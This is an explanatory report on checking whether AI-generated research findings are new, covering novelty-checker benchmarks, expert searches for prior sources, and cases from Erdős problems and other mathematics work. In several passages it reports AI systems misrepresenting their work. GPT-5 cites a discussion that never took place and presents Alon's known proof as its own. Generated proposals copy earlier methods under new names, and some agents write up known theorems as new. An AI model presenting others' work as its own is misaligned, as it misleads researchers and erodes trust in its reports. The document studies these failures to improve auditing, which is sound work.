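If Claude recognised a retrieved source as often as one it was given, its searches found the source about 58% of the time (51.3 / 88.8). On that assumption, Claude missed far more copies because its searches failed to find the source than because it failed to recognise it. GPT-4o may have done better partly because it had written the copies. Two other tools, the academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin, missed all 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

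This test still does not measure coverage, because the 480 papers came from Semantic Scholar searches and so the index already contained them. It also included no new proposals, so it cannot measure the false alarm rate or informedness. To test all three steps, one would choose sources without using the checker's index, for example from the reference lists of review articles, and let the checker search as it normally does.

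*Novel or Not?* (2026) describes a patent examination benchmark that also tests retrieval. An AI agent receives a patent application and has to find the prior art itself in large collections of patents and scientific papers. It can search only documents published before the application's date. The agent decides when to stop searching and writes an assessment with references, so a tester can see whether a wrong verdict came from the search or from the reasoning.

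### Doubtful labels and natural duplicates

The "new" label on the later-published ideas is less reliable than the "known" label on the planted copies. Human annotators compared 45 of the later-published ideas with the 20 nearest earlier papers and judged only 28 to be new. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample, this result suggests that about 60% of the 400 were new relative to the reference set. The false alarm rates in the table therefore count some correct rejections as errors.

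Despite this problem, there is still evidence that some checks reject too many ideas. Of the 28 ideas that the annotators confirmed as new, The AI Scientist's first version rejected 11 and Si and colleagues' filter rejected 24. CLAIMNOV rejected only two of these 28, but it also rejected none of the 17 ideas that the annotators considered already done. The numbers are small and each idea had only one annotator, but the results suggest that CLAIMNOV's low false alarm rate is partly due to leniency.

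A larger set gave a similar result. Opus matched 837 of the 3,000 generated ideas to an earlier paper that seemed to do the same thing. Liu and colleagues ran CLAIMNOV on 407 of these, and it rejected 72, or 18%. These labels are also unreliable, as annotators agreed that the idea had already been done in only 9 of 15 cases. If the same share of the 407 (60%) had already been done, CLAIMNOV caught at most about 30% of them, compared with 97% of the planted copies.

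A simpler version, where the judge read eight abstracts instead of the claim ratings, rejected 55% of the 407, but its false alarm rate on the later-published ideas was 11.8%. An AI system that repeats known work will rarely follow one paper point by point, as a planted copy does, so CLAIMNOV's performance on the generated ideas is probably a better guide to such output than the 97%.

The disputed papers have noisy labels too. A language model extracted the disputes from the reviews. Annotators read 100 of these disputes and judged 59 to be genuine disputes about novelty. Only 40 of the 100 were genuine and also had the earlier work correctly identified.

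Liu and colleagues were also testing their own method. They had used some of the test items to choose CLAIMNOV's final question and cut-offs, though leaving those items out changed the results little, giving a catch rate of 96.5% and a false alarm rate of 0.7%. Sonnet 4.6 had both written the test items and given the final verdicts. When another model gave the verdicts, CLAIMNOV's informedness fell to 0.83 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 0.81 with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the result therefore doesn't depend on using the same model for both tasks, and the drop may be because the other models are weaker judges.

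Results can also change when the model stays the same. The simpler version's false alarms on 150 ideas rose from 13 to 27 when Liu and colleagues sent its prompts to Sonnet 4.6 through a different cloud service. Part of the test is therefore worth repeating after any change of provider.

### Axioms for novelty scores

Planted copies and source removal test a verdict. Liu and Zhai, who also worked on the audit, apply the same idea to scores in their benchmark. Three axioms determine which way a score should move when the reference set changes. If N(P, R) is the novelty of paper P relative to reference set R, they are:

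- **Redundancy:** N(P, R) falls as R covers more of P's content.
- **Relevance:** N(P, R) rises as the papers in R become less relevant to P.
- **Time:** N(P, R) falls as R moves later, because the field has had longer to reach or absorb P's contribution.

The researchers turn each axiom into several *probes*, which are specific changes to the reference set. For relevance, they might score a paper on code generation against papers on drug discovery. For time, they sort the earlier papers by date, split them into four equal groups, and score the paper against each group.

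The next table shows how often five scores moved in the right direction on the benchmark's 1,000 papers, with ties counted as failures. NovaScore, designed for news articles, splits a text into claims and checks each separately. RAG-Novelty rates papers from 1 to 10. The AI Scientist's score is again the probability its judge assigns to "novel", and it was tested on only three of the ten topics.

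| Change to the reference set | Should move | Nearest text | RND | The AI Scientist | NovaScore | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a paraphrase of the paper | Down | 99% | 97% | 73% | 49% | 26% |
| Use a distant topic instead | Up | 100% | 99% | 90% | 45% | 29% |
| Use a neighbouring topic instead | Up | 98% | 93% | 85% | 43% | 29% |
| Remove the works the paper cites | Up | 58% | 79% | 64% | 37% | 23% |
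| Use the second-oldest group instead of the oldest | Down | 73% | 59% | 60% | 31% | 27% |
| Use papers published after it instead of the newest group | Down | 42% | 36% | 40% | 31% | 17% |

Scores based on embeddings handle paraphrases and changes of topic well. They do much worse when two works share ideas but word them differently, as with the earlier works that reviewers named in disputes. Adding the named work lowered RND in 34% of 197 cases. NovaScore rose as often as it fell, so checking claims separately evidently does not guarantee finding the overlap.

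RAG-Novelty's low figures come mostly from ties. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the paper being rated, the rating stayed the same 54% of the time, fell 26% and rose 19%. A whole-number scale makes ties likely, so a score can fail a probe without being wrong about the paper. But a score that doesn't change when that paraphrase is added is of little use for finding prior sources.

The last probe in the table is the least convincing. It assumes that papers published in the months after a paper will have absorbed its new contribution, but only 22% of the papers tested were cited by any paper in that later group. Embedding scores stayed near chance even when the probe was restricted to those cases. However, a later paper can cite the original without repeating its contribution, so a low pass rate may reflect a problem with the axiom as much as with the scores.

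A checker passes a probe if its score moves in the right direction, however small the change. Liu and Zhai reworded all of a paper's claims and scattered them across similar earlier papers, so that the reference set contained everything the paper claimed. The average nearest-text score fell only from 0.230 to 0.206, and average RND fell from 70.2 to 67.4 out of 100. These changes are too small for any cut-off to give a reliable verdict.

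Some apparent successes and failures come from the procedure itself. Si and colleagues' system also ranks ideas in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. In the tournaments on code generation, a paper's rank fell 71% of the time when a copy of it was added and 73% of the time when an unrelated paper was added, so the drop isn't evidence that the judge detected the copy. Another score, SemNovel, uses a new two-dimensional map of the literature for each reference set. It passed the distant-topic probe for at most 40% of papers on any topic this way, but for at least 99% when the map was kept fixed.

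Combining scores helps somewhat. In a version of the benchmark with eight axioms and four embedding-based scores, RND alone passed 71.5% of the checks on average, and a weighted combination passed 75.8%. Choosing separate weights for each check raised the pass rate to 90.1%, but using such weights on a real finding would require knowing in advance how it overlaps with earlier work.

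## Having experts search for the prior source

Planted copies show how a checker handles cases built to test it. To learn how many of a system's own passing outputs are new, experts have to look for the prior source of each output in a sample. In a *source search*, an expert deliberately tries to find the earlier work behind an output that a checker or reviewer has called new. Rating novelty is a different task, and experts who rated the output of one idea generator judged it very differently from experts who searched for its sources.

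### Experts who rated novelty

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 language-processing researchers to write one idea each about prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the ideas in one style. In a small test, experts could then tell the two kinds apart only half the time. For the main comparison, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. They rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84, on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference remained significant when Si and colleagues averaged the scores for each idea, and when they compared the scores each reviewer gave to AI and human ideas.

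On this scale, a 5 meant that an idea differed from existing ones but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed enough. An 8 required major differences from all existing ideas. The reviewers therefore rated the average AI idea as close to novel enough to publish, but well short of clearly new.

The AI ideas had also been through much more selection. The system generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct, and ranked the distinct ones in a tournament. The human writers submitted one idea each, and 37 of the 49 came up with theirs during the study. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the result compares two processes of generation and selection, and such studies should report how much generation and selection went into the ideas that reviewers saw.

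The review form encouraged reviewers to search online for related work, with anything available before July 2024 counting as existing work. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to show that an idea was not novel. But they spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, during which they also had to judge feasibility, likely effectiveness, excitement and overall quality, and give written reasons. In the other 218 reviews, a high novelty score could mean that the reviewer had searched and found nothing, or had not searched.

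For a later study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly selected human or AI idea. When other experts reviewed the resulting short papers, the human ideas scored higher on many measures. This is a reason to distrust ratings of unexecuted ideas, but it doesn't show whether any of the ideas had a prior source.

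### Experts who looked for the source

Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts to presume that each document was plagiarised and search for what it had copied. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' generator, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist. The experts considered only papers available by April 2024, the training cut-off of the model behind the generator. They scored each document for similarity to earlier work, and if it scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the suspected sources' authors.

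| Score | Meaning | Documents | Confirmed by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point by point | 9 (18%) | 7 (14%) |
| 4 | Much of the method mixes two or three earlier works | 9 (18%) | 5 (10%) |
| 3 | Decent similarity to existing methods, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 (32%) | |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance, mostly new | 14 (28%) | |
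| 1 | Completely new | 2 (4%) | |

The source authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had copied their methods or borrowed heavily from them. Counting six more documents whose source authors Gupta and Pruthi could not reach raises the share to 36%. Another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work.

A score of 5 is the clearest sign that a prior source exists. A document with a score of 4 might still contain something new if nobody had combined those works before, so each of its claims needs checking. On this evidence, the 32% with partial overlap can't be classed as either known findings or clear discoveries.

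One of the copied documents was among Si and colleagues' published examples. It proposed "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way to estimate how confident a language model should be by comparing several of its answers. Gupta and Pruthi matched each step of the method to a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, who agreed with the match. The proposal renamed the parts, for example calling the paper's weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". The paper had been online for more than a year before the reviewers' cut-off date, but no reviewer identified it as the source. The reviewers gave the proposal an average overall score of 6, just above the threshold for acceptance at a major conference.

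Automated detectors also did badly on these documents. All the documents with a score of 5 had passed the plagiarism checks built into the systems that wrote them. Gupta and Pruthi also gave the 12 confirmed cases to OpenScholar, which suggested four or five related papers for each but included the true source for only one. Turnitin found none of the sources. In their test with planted copies, detection also failed mainly at the search step.

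The instruction probably explains much of the difference between the two groups of experts, but the groups differed in other ways too. Gupta and Pruthi's experts often spent more than an hour on a document, about twice as long as the earlier reviewers did, and they answered a narrower question. A controlled experiment would randomly assign experts to two groups, give both the same documents and time, and change only the instruction. The two results are compatible, since AI ideas can seem newer than human ones on average even if a quarter of them are copies.

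### Objections to the 24%

With only 50 documents, the 95% interval around 24% runs from about 14% to 37%. Forty of the documents came from one generator, which used a model from 2024 and worked only on language-processing topics. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what a current system would produce in another field, such as chemistry.

The published examples raised the overall rate, since five of those 14 documents had confirmed sources, compared with seven of the 36 new proposals (19%). Gupta and Pruthi told the paper's peer reviewers that Gupta, one of the 13 experts, had assessed ten of the examples during early exploratory work. The 19% is therefore the more reliable figure, although each expert chose three of five proposals and may have picked those that looked familiar. Only one expert scored each new proposal, so some sources may also have been missed.

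Two peer reviewers objected that experts who presume plagiarism will tend to see it. Gupta and Pruthi replied that the task is like looking for software bugs, where people who expect bugs find more of them and anyone can then confirm they are real. This answer works well for a point-by-point match but less well for a score of 4, where the expert must judge how much borrowing is "significant".

The source authors' replies suggest that the experts scored some documents too high. The source authors lowered the score by one point in a third of cases and by two or more in another 22%. The published counts imply that they judged 18 documents, of which 12 kept a score of 4 or 5 and six fell below 4. If two-thirds of the six unconfirmed cases had also kept such a score, the total would be about 16 of 50, or 32%. Source authors have an interest in receiving credit, but they evidently didn't just agree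 with the experts.

The experts examined no human-written proposals, so the study can't show that AI systems copy more than people do. To address this objection, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model extract complaints of plagiarism from old peer reviews of 990 human papers. Reviewers had complained of plagiarism in 0.8% to 6.3% of the papers, depending on the conference. The comparison is unequal because those reviewers, unlike the experts, had not been told to presume plagiarism. By Gupta and Pruthi's own argument, they would have missed much of it. A fair comparison would have experts search for the sources of both human and AI proposals without knowing which were which.

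The missing control group matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a system's outputs are new, because the 12 confirmed sources exist regardless of the rate among human researchers.

### Choosing the experts and the sample

Experts who search for a prior source should have published on the finding's specific topic, since general competence in the field is not enough. In Si and colleagues' study, the median reviewer had read several papers on the topic but published none. If a finding's claims belong to different literatures, they need different experts. In the invented example about salty irrigation water, a tomato specialist could check the claims about sugar, but the claim about offspring needs someone who knows how plants pass on responses to stress. The experts should not include anyone who built the system. An expert who feels unqualified to check an output should be able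 to hand it to someone else, but the output has to stay in the sample.

The sample should be random, because published examples and top-ranked outputs have been selected and may not represent the system's output as a whole. In the error model, the system produced 1,000 findings, of which the checker passed 486 and rejected 514. A reasonable audit might randomly draw 100 of the passes and 50 of the rejections. The rejections are needed to measure false alarms, which an audit of passes alone can't detect. The experts should receive all 150 findings in random order, without the checker's verdicts or explanations.

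A few findings with known but obscure prior sources are also worth adding to the sample, because the share of these that the experts trace gives a rough idea of how many real sources they miss. Any finding that the system's owner plans to announce needs its own source search, whether or not it is in the sample.

### Searching and recording

Experts should assume that someone has already reported the finding and try to find out where. They should first write down any earlier work they remember, before search results influence them. They can then restate each claim in the field's own vocabulary and in a more general form, and search at least two collections with different coverage. They should follow the references in the closest paper and look through later papers that cite it. They should also check the tables, figures and supplements of the most promising papers.

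Two experts should search independently for the source of each output. A limit of two hours each seems sensible, given that Gupta and Pruthi's experts often needed more than one hour. Checking 150 outputs would then take at most 600 hours, and less in practice because an expert can stop after finding a clear source.

Noting the time of each discovery helps to show whether the limit is long enough. Suppose one expert group finds 52 sources: 34 in the first half hour of searching, 12 in the second, 4 in the third and 2 in the fourth. Another half hour would probably add few. If 10 of the 52 had turned up in the final half hour, the limit would be too short. (Even a long series of empty half hours can't rule out a source in a language that none of the experts reads.)

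Every search should end with a record of the closest earlier work, even if it is not close. The record needs four things:

- the document, its date, and the page, table or figure that matters
- for each claim, whether the document contains it, directly implies it, partly overlaps with it or does neither
- what remains new if the document is correct
- the queries, collections, languages and minutes spent

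If experts who find no prior source record the closest work they did find, a specialist can see at once whether they were looking in the right area. A later reader can't check a bare "nothing found".

### Settling disagreements and writing to authors

The expert who searches should presume that a prior source exists. A different expert, without that presumption, should then read the finding beside the proposed source and decide, claim by claim, whether they match. Separating the roles is the best protection against the bias that Gupta and Pruthi's reviewers worried about.

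If only one expert finds a source, the two can settle the question by reading it. If it contains the finding, the finding is already known. If they disagree about whether the overlap is large enough, a third expert can decide, and the report should include how often this happened. Cases that remain unresolved belong in a separate category, and the report should give the final estimate both with and without them.

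If the checker rejected an output, the experts are shown the document it named as the prior source after they finish their search, and they judge whether that document contains the finding. The rejection counts as a false alarm only if the document doesn't contain the finding and the experts found no other source that does.

It makes sense to write to the source's authors if the match is still debatable after this internal review, or if someone intends to publish an accusation of copying. The message should quote the finding and the relevant passage, and ask how the two are similar and different. Asking whether the system plagiarised their work invites a less careful answer. If the authors don't reply, the match stays unconfirmed, a distinction Gupta and Pruthi make by reporting separate totals.

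If no source has turned up, it is also worth writing to the researchers behind the closest work before a public announcement. They may know of an earlier report or have one in press. Miotti's further reading list already included the paper that showed the Maya site, so writing to its authors would very likely have settled the question in advance.

### Correcting the number of new findings

Suppose that the experts search for the sources of the 100 sampled passes and find none for 39. The best estimate is then that 39% of the 486 passes, or about 190 findings, are new. For a sample share p from n outputs, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

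[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 0.39 and n = 100, this gives about 30% to 49%, or roughly 146 to 237 new findings among the 486 that the checker passed. The interval is slightly too wide because the sample includes a fifth of those findings. A sample of 25 with a similar result would give a range of about 23% to 59%, which is too imprecise for most purposes.

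The 190 is an upper estimate if the experts miss any sources, because each missed source makes a known finding look new. Let u be the share of sampled passes without a source, and s the share of existing sources that the experts find. If the experts never name a false source, the share that is truly new is

1 − (1 − u)/s.

With u = 0.39, the estimated share of new findings is 39% (190 findings) if the experts find every prior source, 32% (157) if they find nine in ten, and 24% (115) if they find eight in ten. The last estimate falls below the interval, which accounts for sampling error but not for missed sources.

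The overlap between the two experts' results gives an estimate of s. Suppose the first experts found sources for 52 of the 100 passes, the second experts for 45, and both for 36. Together they found 52 + 45 − 36 = 61. If the two searches were independent, the estimated number of known findings is about 52 × 45 / 36 = 65, so the experts missed about four. That lowers the estimate to 35 new findings per 100, or about 170 in all. Both groups will tend to miss the same obscure sources, so even 170 is probably too high.

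Experts can also name sources that don't really contain the finding, which makes the count of new findings too low. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, the source authors rejected a third of the suspected sources, so an audit that skips this second reading could produce a count that is too high or too low.

Checking a sample of the rejected outputs makes it possible to estimate the checker's false alarm rate and catch rate. Suppose that 1 of the 50 sampled rejections is a false alarm. That suggests about 10 new findings among the 514 rejections, and so about 200 among all 1,000 outputs. The false alarm rate would be 10/200, or 5%. The catch rate would be about 63%, since the checker would have rejected roughly 504 of 800 known findings.

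These last figures are much less certain than the estimate for the passes. The 95% interval for 1 in 50 is about 0.4% to 10.5%, or 2 to 54 new findings among the rejections. If there are 190 new findings among the passes, the false alarm rate could be from 1% to 22%. Anyone who mainly worries about losing good ideas should sample more rejections.

Missed sources can badly distort this part of the audit. If experts overlooked the source of 5% of the 504 known findings that the checker rejected, about 25 correct rejections would look like false alarms, compared with 10 real false alarms. The experts therefore need to see the document the checker named before they reach a final verdict.

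### What a report should state

Besides the reference set, readers need to know how hard anyone looked. The table shows what the owner of the invented system might report.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference set | Titles and abstracts of English-language plant science papers from one named index, 1950 to November 2026 |
| Dates | Findings produced on 3 November 2026, automated check on 10 November, expert searches completed on 5 December |
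| Generation and selection | 1,000 findings, all of them checked, with no earlier filter |
| Judge settings | Model and version, full prompt, ten abstracts per finding, one call, and the share of verdicts that changed when the prompt did |
| Search effort | Two experts per finding, up to two hours each, two indexes and one database, in English and German |
| Audit sample | 100 of 486 passes and 50 of 514 rejections, drawn at random, with the verdicts hidden |
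| Audit result | No source for 39 passes, one false alarm among the rejections, and the number of disputed and unconfirmed matches |

The headline figure should be the audited one. In this example, the report should say that at most about 190 of the 486 findings that passed the checker are new, with a sampling interval of 146 to 237, and that any prior sources the experts missed would lower the figure. It would be wrong to say "the system made 486 new discoveries", and "the checker passed 486 findings" is true but likely to mislead.

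A single finding should be described as "no prior source found as of 5 December 2026", followed by the closest earlier work. Unlike "new", this description of the search would still be accurate if someone later found an older paper. Later readers can use the date to see which publications the experts could not have seen. If a source turns up, the owner should add it to the original announcement, where people who come across the claim will see it.

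## What searches for prior sources found in mathematics and biology

Mathematics is a good field for following AI findings from announcement to verification because mathematicians keep public lists of open problems. When an AI system solves one, other people often look for an earlier solution and post what they find. Biology has no comparable lists, which makes claims of novelty much harder to settle, as a dispute over an enzyme system that AI agents found in virus DNA shows.

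### What "listed as open" is worth

If a list gives a problem as open, whoever keeps the list knows of no solution. For a famous problem, this is strong evidence that none exists. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. Nobody had to search the literature to learn whether someone had proved it before. Mathematicians had been trying for more than 160 years, and many had published theorems that assume the hypothesis, so they would all have heard of a proof. What needed checking was whether this one was correct. (A search can still matter for individual steps, which may have prior sources even if the theorem has none.)

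For an obscure problem, the label "open" is weak evidence that no solution has been published. Paul Erdős posed a very large number of problems across more than 1,500 papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which on 31 October 2025 listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies from OpenAI and outside researchers, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" on the site means, in practice, roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 before finding that a 1976 paper had solved it. That paper was hard to search for because its title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify the problem.

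Even a fairly accurate list of open problems can mislead, because AI systems don't solve a random selection of them. Suppose that 5% of the 685 open problems, about 34, have a forgotten solution. These are probably easier than the rest, since somebody managed to solve them, and the solutions may be in a model's training text. If a system solves 30% of them and 1% of the truly open problems, it will produce about ten old solutions and six or seven new ones. About 60% of its solutions will already have been known, even though the list is 95% accurate.

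Lists of open problems also need repeated correction. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems that AI agents helped to assemble and audit, dropped a group theory question after a second review because the answer was already in the literature. The same revision reclassified four "open" problems that mathematicians or AI systems had resolved during 2026.

### The solutions GPT-5 found in print

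GPT-5 found published solutions, some of them decades old, to Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. In October 2025, people at OpenAI publicised these problems as ones the model had solved.

OpenAI's later account correctly describes the work as a literature search. Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to each open problem, or a screenshot of it, and told it to look for a solution despite the "open" label. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten others. For another problem, number 848, it produced a new idea that, combined with suggestions from three commenters on the site, settled the question.

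The prior sources show why earlier searches had failed:

- Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper full of problems, which has about 700 citations. Anyone following those citations by hand would have needed a very long time. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt.
- Problem 515 asks whether a certain integral stays finite along some path. A 1984 paper proves a more general theorem about what are called subharmonic functions, and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. To recognise the match, a reader has to know that the logarithm of the function in the problem is subharmonic, and then check that the paper's definition covers the points where that logarithm is infinite.
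- Christian Pommerenke settled problem 1043 in 1961, in a brief comment between two theorems. The reviewer for MathSciNet, a database of reviews of mathematical papers, overlooked it. Most of the actual work is in an earlier paper in German.

A keyword search would probably have missed all three. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely reported finding a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. This is much better than the results from the keyword-based novelty checkers described earlier, and it suggests that a strong model with web access is now one of the better tools for finding prior sources. Verifying a solution also takes far less time once the model has identified the document.

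Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others then began recording on the site when searches with GPT-5 and other models had found no solution to a problem. Sawhney and Sellke call such a record a "soft certificate" that the solution is unlikely to be in print. The records are public, so later searchers can build on them. But the searches are not independent, since language models probably have trouble with the same papers.

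### A proof without its source

The same collection includes a case in which GPT-5 made the opposite mistake and presented a known proof as its own. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who study error-correcting codes, had wondered for years how many constraints a particular kind of code needs. The code's positions correspond to the possible connections between n points, and it must never contain the pattern formed by taking some of the points and connecting all of them to each other.

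GPT-5 first gave a series of faulty arguments for a wrong answer, including one that cited an online discussion that never took place. When challenged, it produced an elegant proof that at least n/2 constraints, rounded down, are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then worked out themselves that this many is also enough, so they had an exact answer.

They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result, with exactly the same proof as GPT-5's, nearly three years earlier. When someone then asked GPT-5 Pro in a new session whether it knew anything about the question, it gave the right answer and named Alon's paper.

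One successful query is weak evidence, especially since it came after the researchers knew what to look for. But the prompt did not mention Alon, and such a query takes little effort. A model constructing a proof won't necessarily report where the idea came from, so it makes sense to start a fresh session afterward, state the theorem and ask only where it has appeared before.

### 700 conjectures and Gemini

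In the most informative study of this kind, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave Aletheia all 700 conjectures that Bloom's database then listed as open. Aletheia is a Google DeepMind research agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. An AI verifier cut the 700 to 212 candidates. Human reviewers reduced these to 27, and then to 13 problems that Aletheia had correctly addressed.

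The number of new solutions among the 13 kept falling. The researchers at one point put it at nine. In February 2026, a few days after the paper appeared, a reader identified another prior source, which brought the count down to five, with the other eight already in the literature. The count fell because people found more of the earlier work, while Aletheia's proofs stayed the same. A later summary, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), puts the number at four.

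Some of the eight were published solutions that Aletheia located. In at least four cases, it produced a correct proof of its own, and someone later found an earlier proof. The researchers call these independent rediscoveries.

| Problem | Prior source | Why people missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 397 | A question from a test used to select China's mathematics olympiad team | It was a competition exercise, not research |
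| 659 | A 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer with essentially the same result | It was on a blog, and did not treat every case |
| 935 (second of three questions) | A comment by Wouter van Doorn from November 2025 | It was on the page of a different Erdős problem |
| 1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai | They seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question |

At least four of the nine or more problems that Aletheia solved by itself already had a solution, or nearly had one. None of these results appears in the title or abstract of its earlier source, so a checker limited to titles and abstracts would have passed all four as new.

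Problem 397 shows how different it can be to check that a result is correct and that it is new. The central binomial coefficient of m, written here as C(m), is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Erdős and Graham asked whether only finitely many products of such numbers, each using different values of m, are equal to each other. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, because for every whole number k from 3 upwards,

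C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1).

With k = 3, the formula becomes 20 × 70 × C(50) = 6 × 924 × C(49). Since C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), both sides equal 5,544 × C(49). A student could confirm the general formula in a few minutes. Nothing in it indicates that it was once an exam question, and one person discussing the exam online thought the question was too easy.

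### Rediscovered or remembered

Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs to see whether it had opened the prior sources while working. The search can rule out copying during the run, but it can't detect a solution the model may have absorbed in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

The evidence strongly suggests that Aletheia rediscovered the solution to problem 935 independently. Van Doorn posted the comment after the model's knowledge cut-off, and according to the logs, Aletheia never opened the page. Experts also know the argument well, and it is at about the level of a graduate exercise, so it is not surprising that two solvers found it. For problem 1089, the researchers think subconscious plagiarism is very likely. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper, but it repeatedly cited the sequel, which has nearly identical bibliographic details.

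Both solutions were already in the literature. Feng and colleagues give the original authors all the credit and conclude that the problems had remained "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult.

In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn against dividing 13 by 700 and calling the result a 2% success rate. The 13 include both new proofs and old ones that the system found, and the AI verifier may have rejected correct solutions before a person saw them. The rate for new results alone is at most 5 out of 700, or about 0.7%, and finding another prior source could lower it further.

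### Questions left in Banach space papers

Most unsolved questions in mathematics are not on any list. Researchers mention them at the end of a paper. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) looked for such questions in their own field, the theory of Banach spaces. A Banach space is a kind of vector space, often with infinitely many dimensions, in which every vector has a length.

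A program scanned research papers for phrases that signal an open problem, and 1,433 papers qualified. AI agents then read the passages and tried to answer the questions. The instructions told them to search the literature before calling anything a full solution, and to record an existing answer and move on if they found one. The pipeline kept separate counts for different outcomes:

| Outcome | Records | Source papers |
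|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 126 | 124 |
| Counterexample | 102 | 101 |
| Partial result | 211 | 185 |
| Conditional result | 14 | 14 |
| Already answered in the literature | 140 | 137 |
| Answer implied by known work | 116 | 114 |
| All of the above | 709 | 653 |

The first column counts results, and the second counts the different papers that the questions came from. The first number is usually larger because one paper can contain two questions, or the agents can obtain two partial results on the same question. The second column adds up to 675 instead of 653 because some papers appear in more than one row.

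A question counts as "already answered" if another paper explicitly answers it. An answer is "implied" if an existing theorem settles the question, but only after the agent reformulates the theorem or the question, or notices that two concepts are the same. Neither counts as a new result of the project.

Together, the two rows contain 256 records, compared with 228 full solutions and counterexamples, so the agents found an existing answer slightly more often than they claimed a complete answer of their own. The implied answers are particularly important for anyone designing a checker. If the agents had missed the 116 implied answers and proved those results themselves, about a third of their apparent solutions would have followed from known theorems.

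The pipeline itself assigned the label "full solution" in these 126 cases, and Acuaviva and Acuaviva say that the label guarantees neither that the proof is correct nor that the result is new. They had reviewed 41 other packets (the write-ups that the agents prepare for human readers), verifying 31 and rejecting ten. This 76% verification rate can't be applied to the rest, because the researchers chose which outputs were worth checking. They also describe agents that found a theorem in the literature and at first wrote as if they had proved something new. The literature searches were not exhaustive, and Acuaviva and Acuaviva treat every claim of novelty as provisional until specialists have looked further.

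### Problem 728 and its neighbours

Erdős problem 728 is the best-known case in which a deliberate search found no prior source. The problem is to determine how large a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly, where "!" denotes a factorial, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own.

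Kevin Barreto, who ran the system, announced a proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument, and a system called Aristotle had translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof was valid, but the website's statement of the problem was vague, and people on its forum decided that Barreto had solved only one interpretation of it. Within two days, the AI had proved the version they considered correct. Lean could be used to verify both proofs, but not to determine which statement Erdős had meant or whether anyone had already proved it.

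A forum member called KoishiChan then searched for an earlier solution and found none. This search deserves more weight than most because KoishiChan had often found prior sources for problems that AI had supposedly solved. Even so, Sothanaphan describes the result only as a solution with no prior literature found as of the date of writing.

However, Carl Pomerance had studied similar divisibility questions in a 2015 paper. When forum members asked him about the new proof, he replied on 11 January that his argument could probably be modified to give a similar result, using a lemma identical to one in the AI's proof. He then wrote up the modified argument, with slightly stronger bounds. The 2015 paper is probably not a prior source, since nobody had made the modification and it needed an extra lemma. But the finding, though new, was close to what was known, since a specialist could evidently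 make the modification within days.

AI systems also solved problems 729 and 401 in the same week, and both needed only modifications of the same argument. Counting all three solutions as separate discoveries would overstate the amount of new mathematics.

The website essentially has only two labels, "open" and "solved". A community wiki on AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which Jiang and colleagues discuss, makes finer distinctions. It separates full solutions from partial ones, and AI solutions for which nobody has found an earlier solution from those for which somebody has. It has a separate heading for problems where AI only located the literature. A problem can move between these categories when someone finds a source. This is a sensible way to publish novelty claims, because a correction changes the entry people already consult.

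### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released far more results than a forum could check in this way. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and about half were unverified at release.

These figures don't show how many of the results were new or how many had a prior source, because 722 is the number of documents and verification establishes only that a proof is correct. The number with a prior source could be substantial if many of the 4,000 problems were obscure. The model produced a family of results for roughly one problem in eleven, and as in the example with 685 problems, the problems it could solve may include a disproportionate share of those that someone had already solved.

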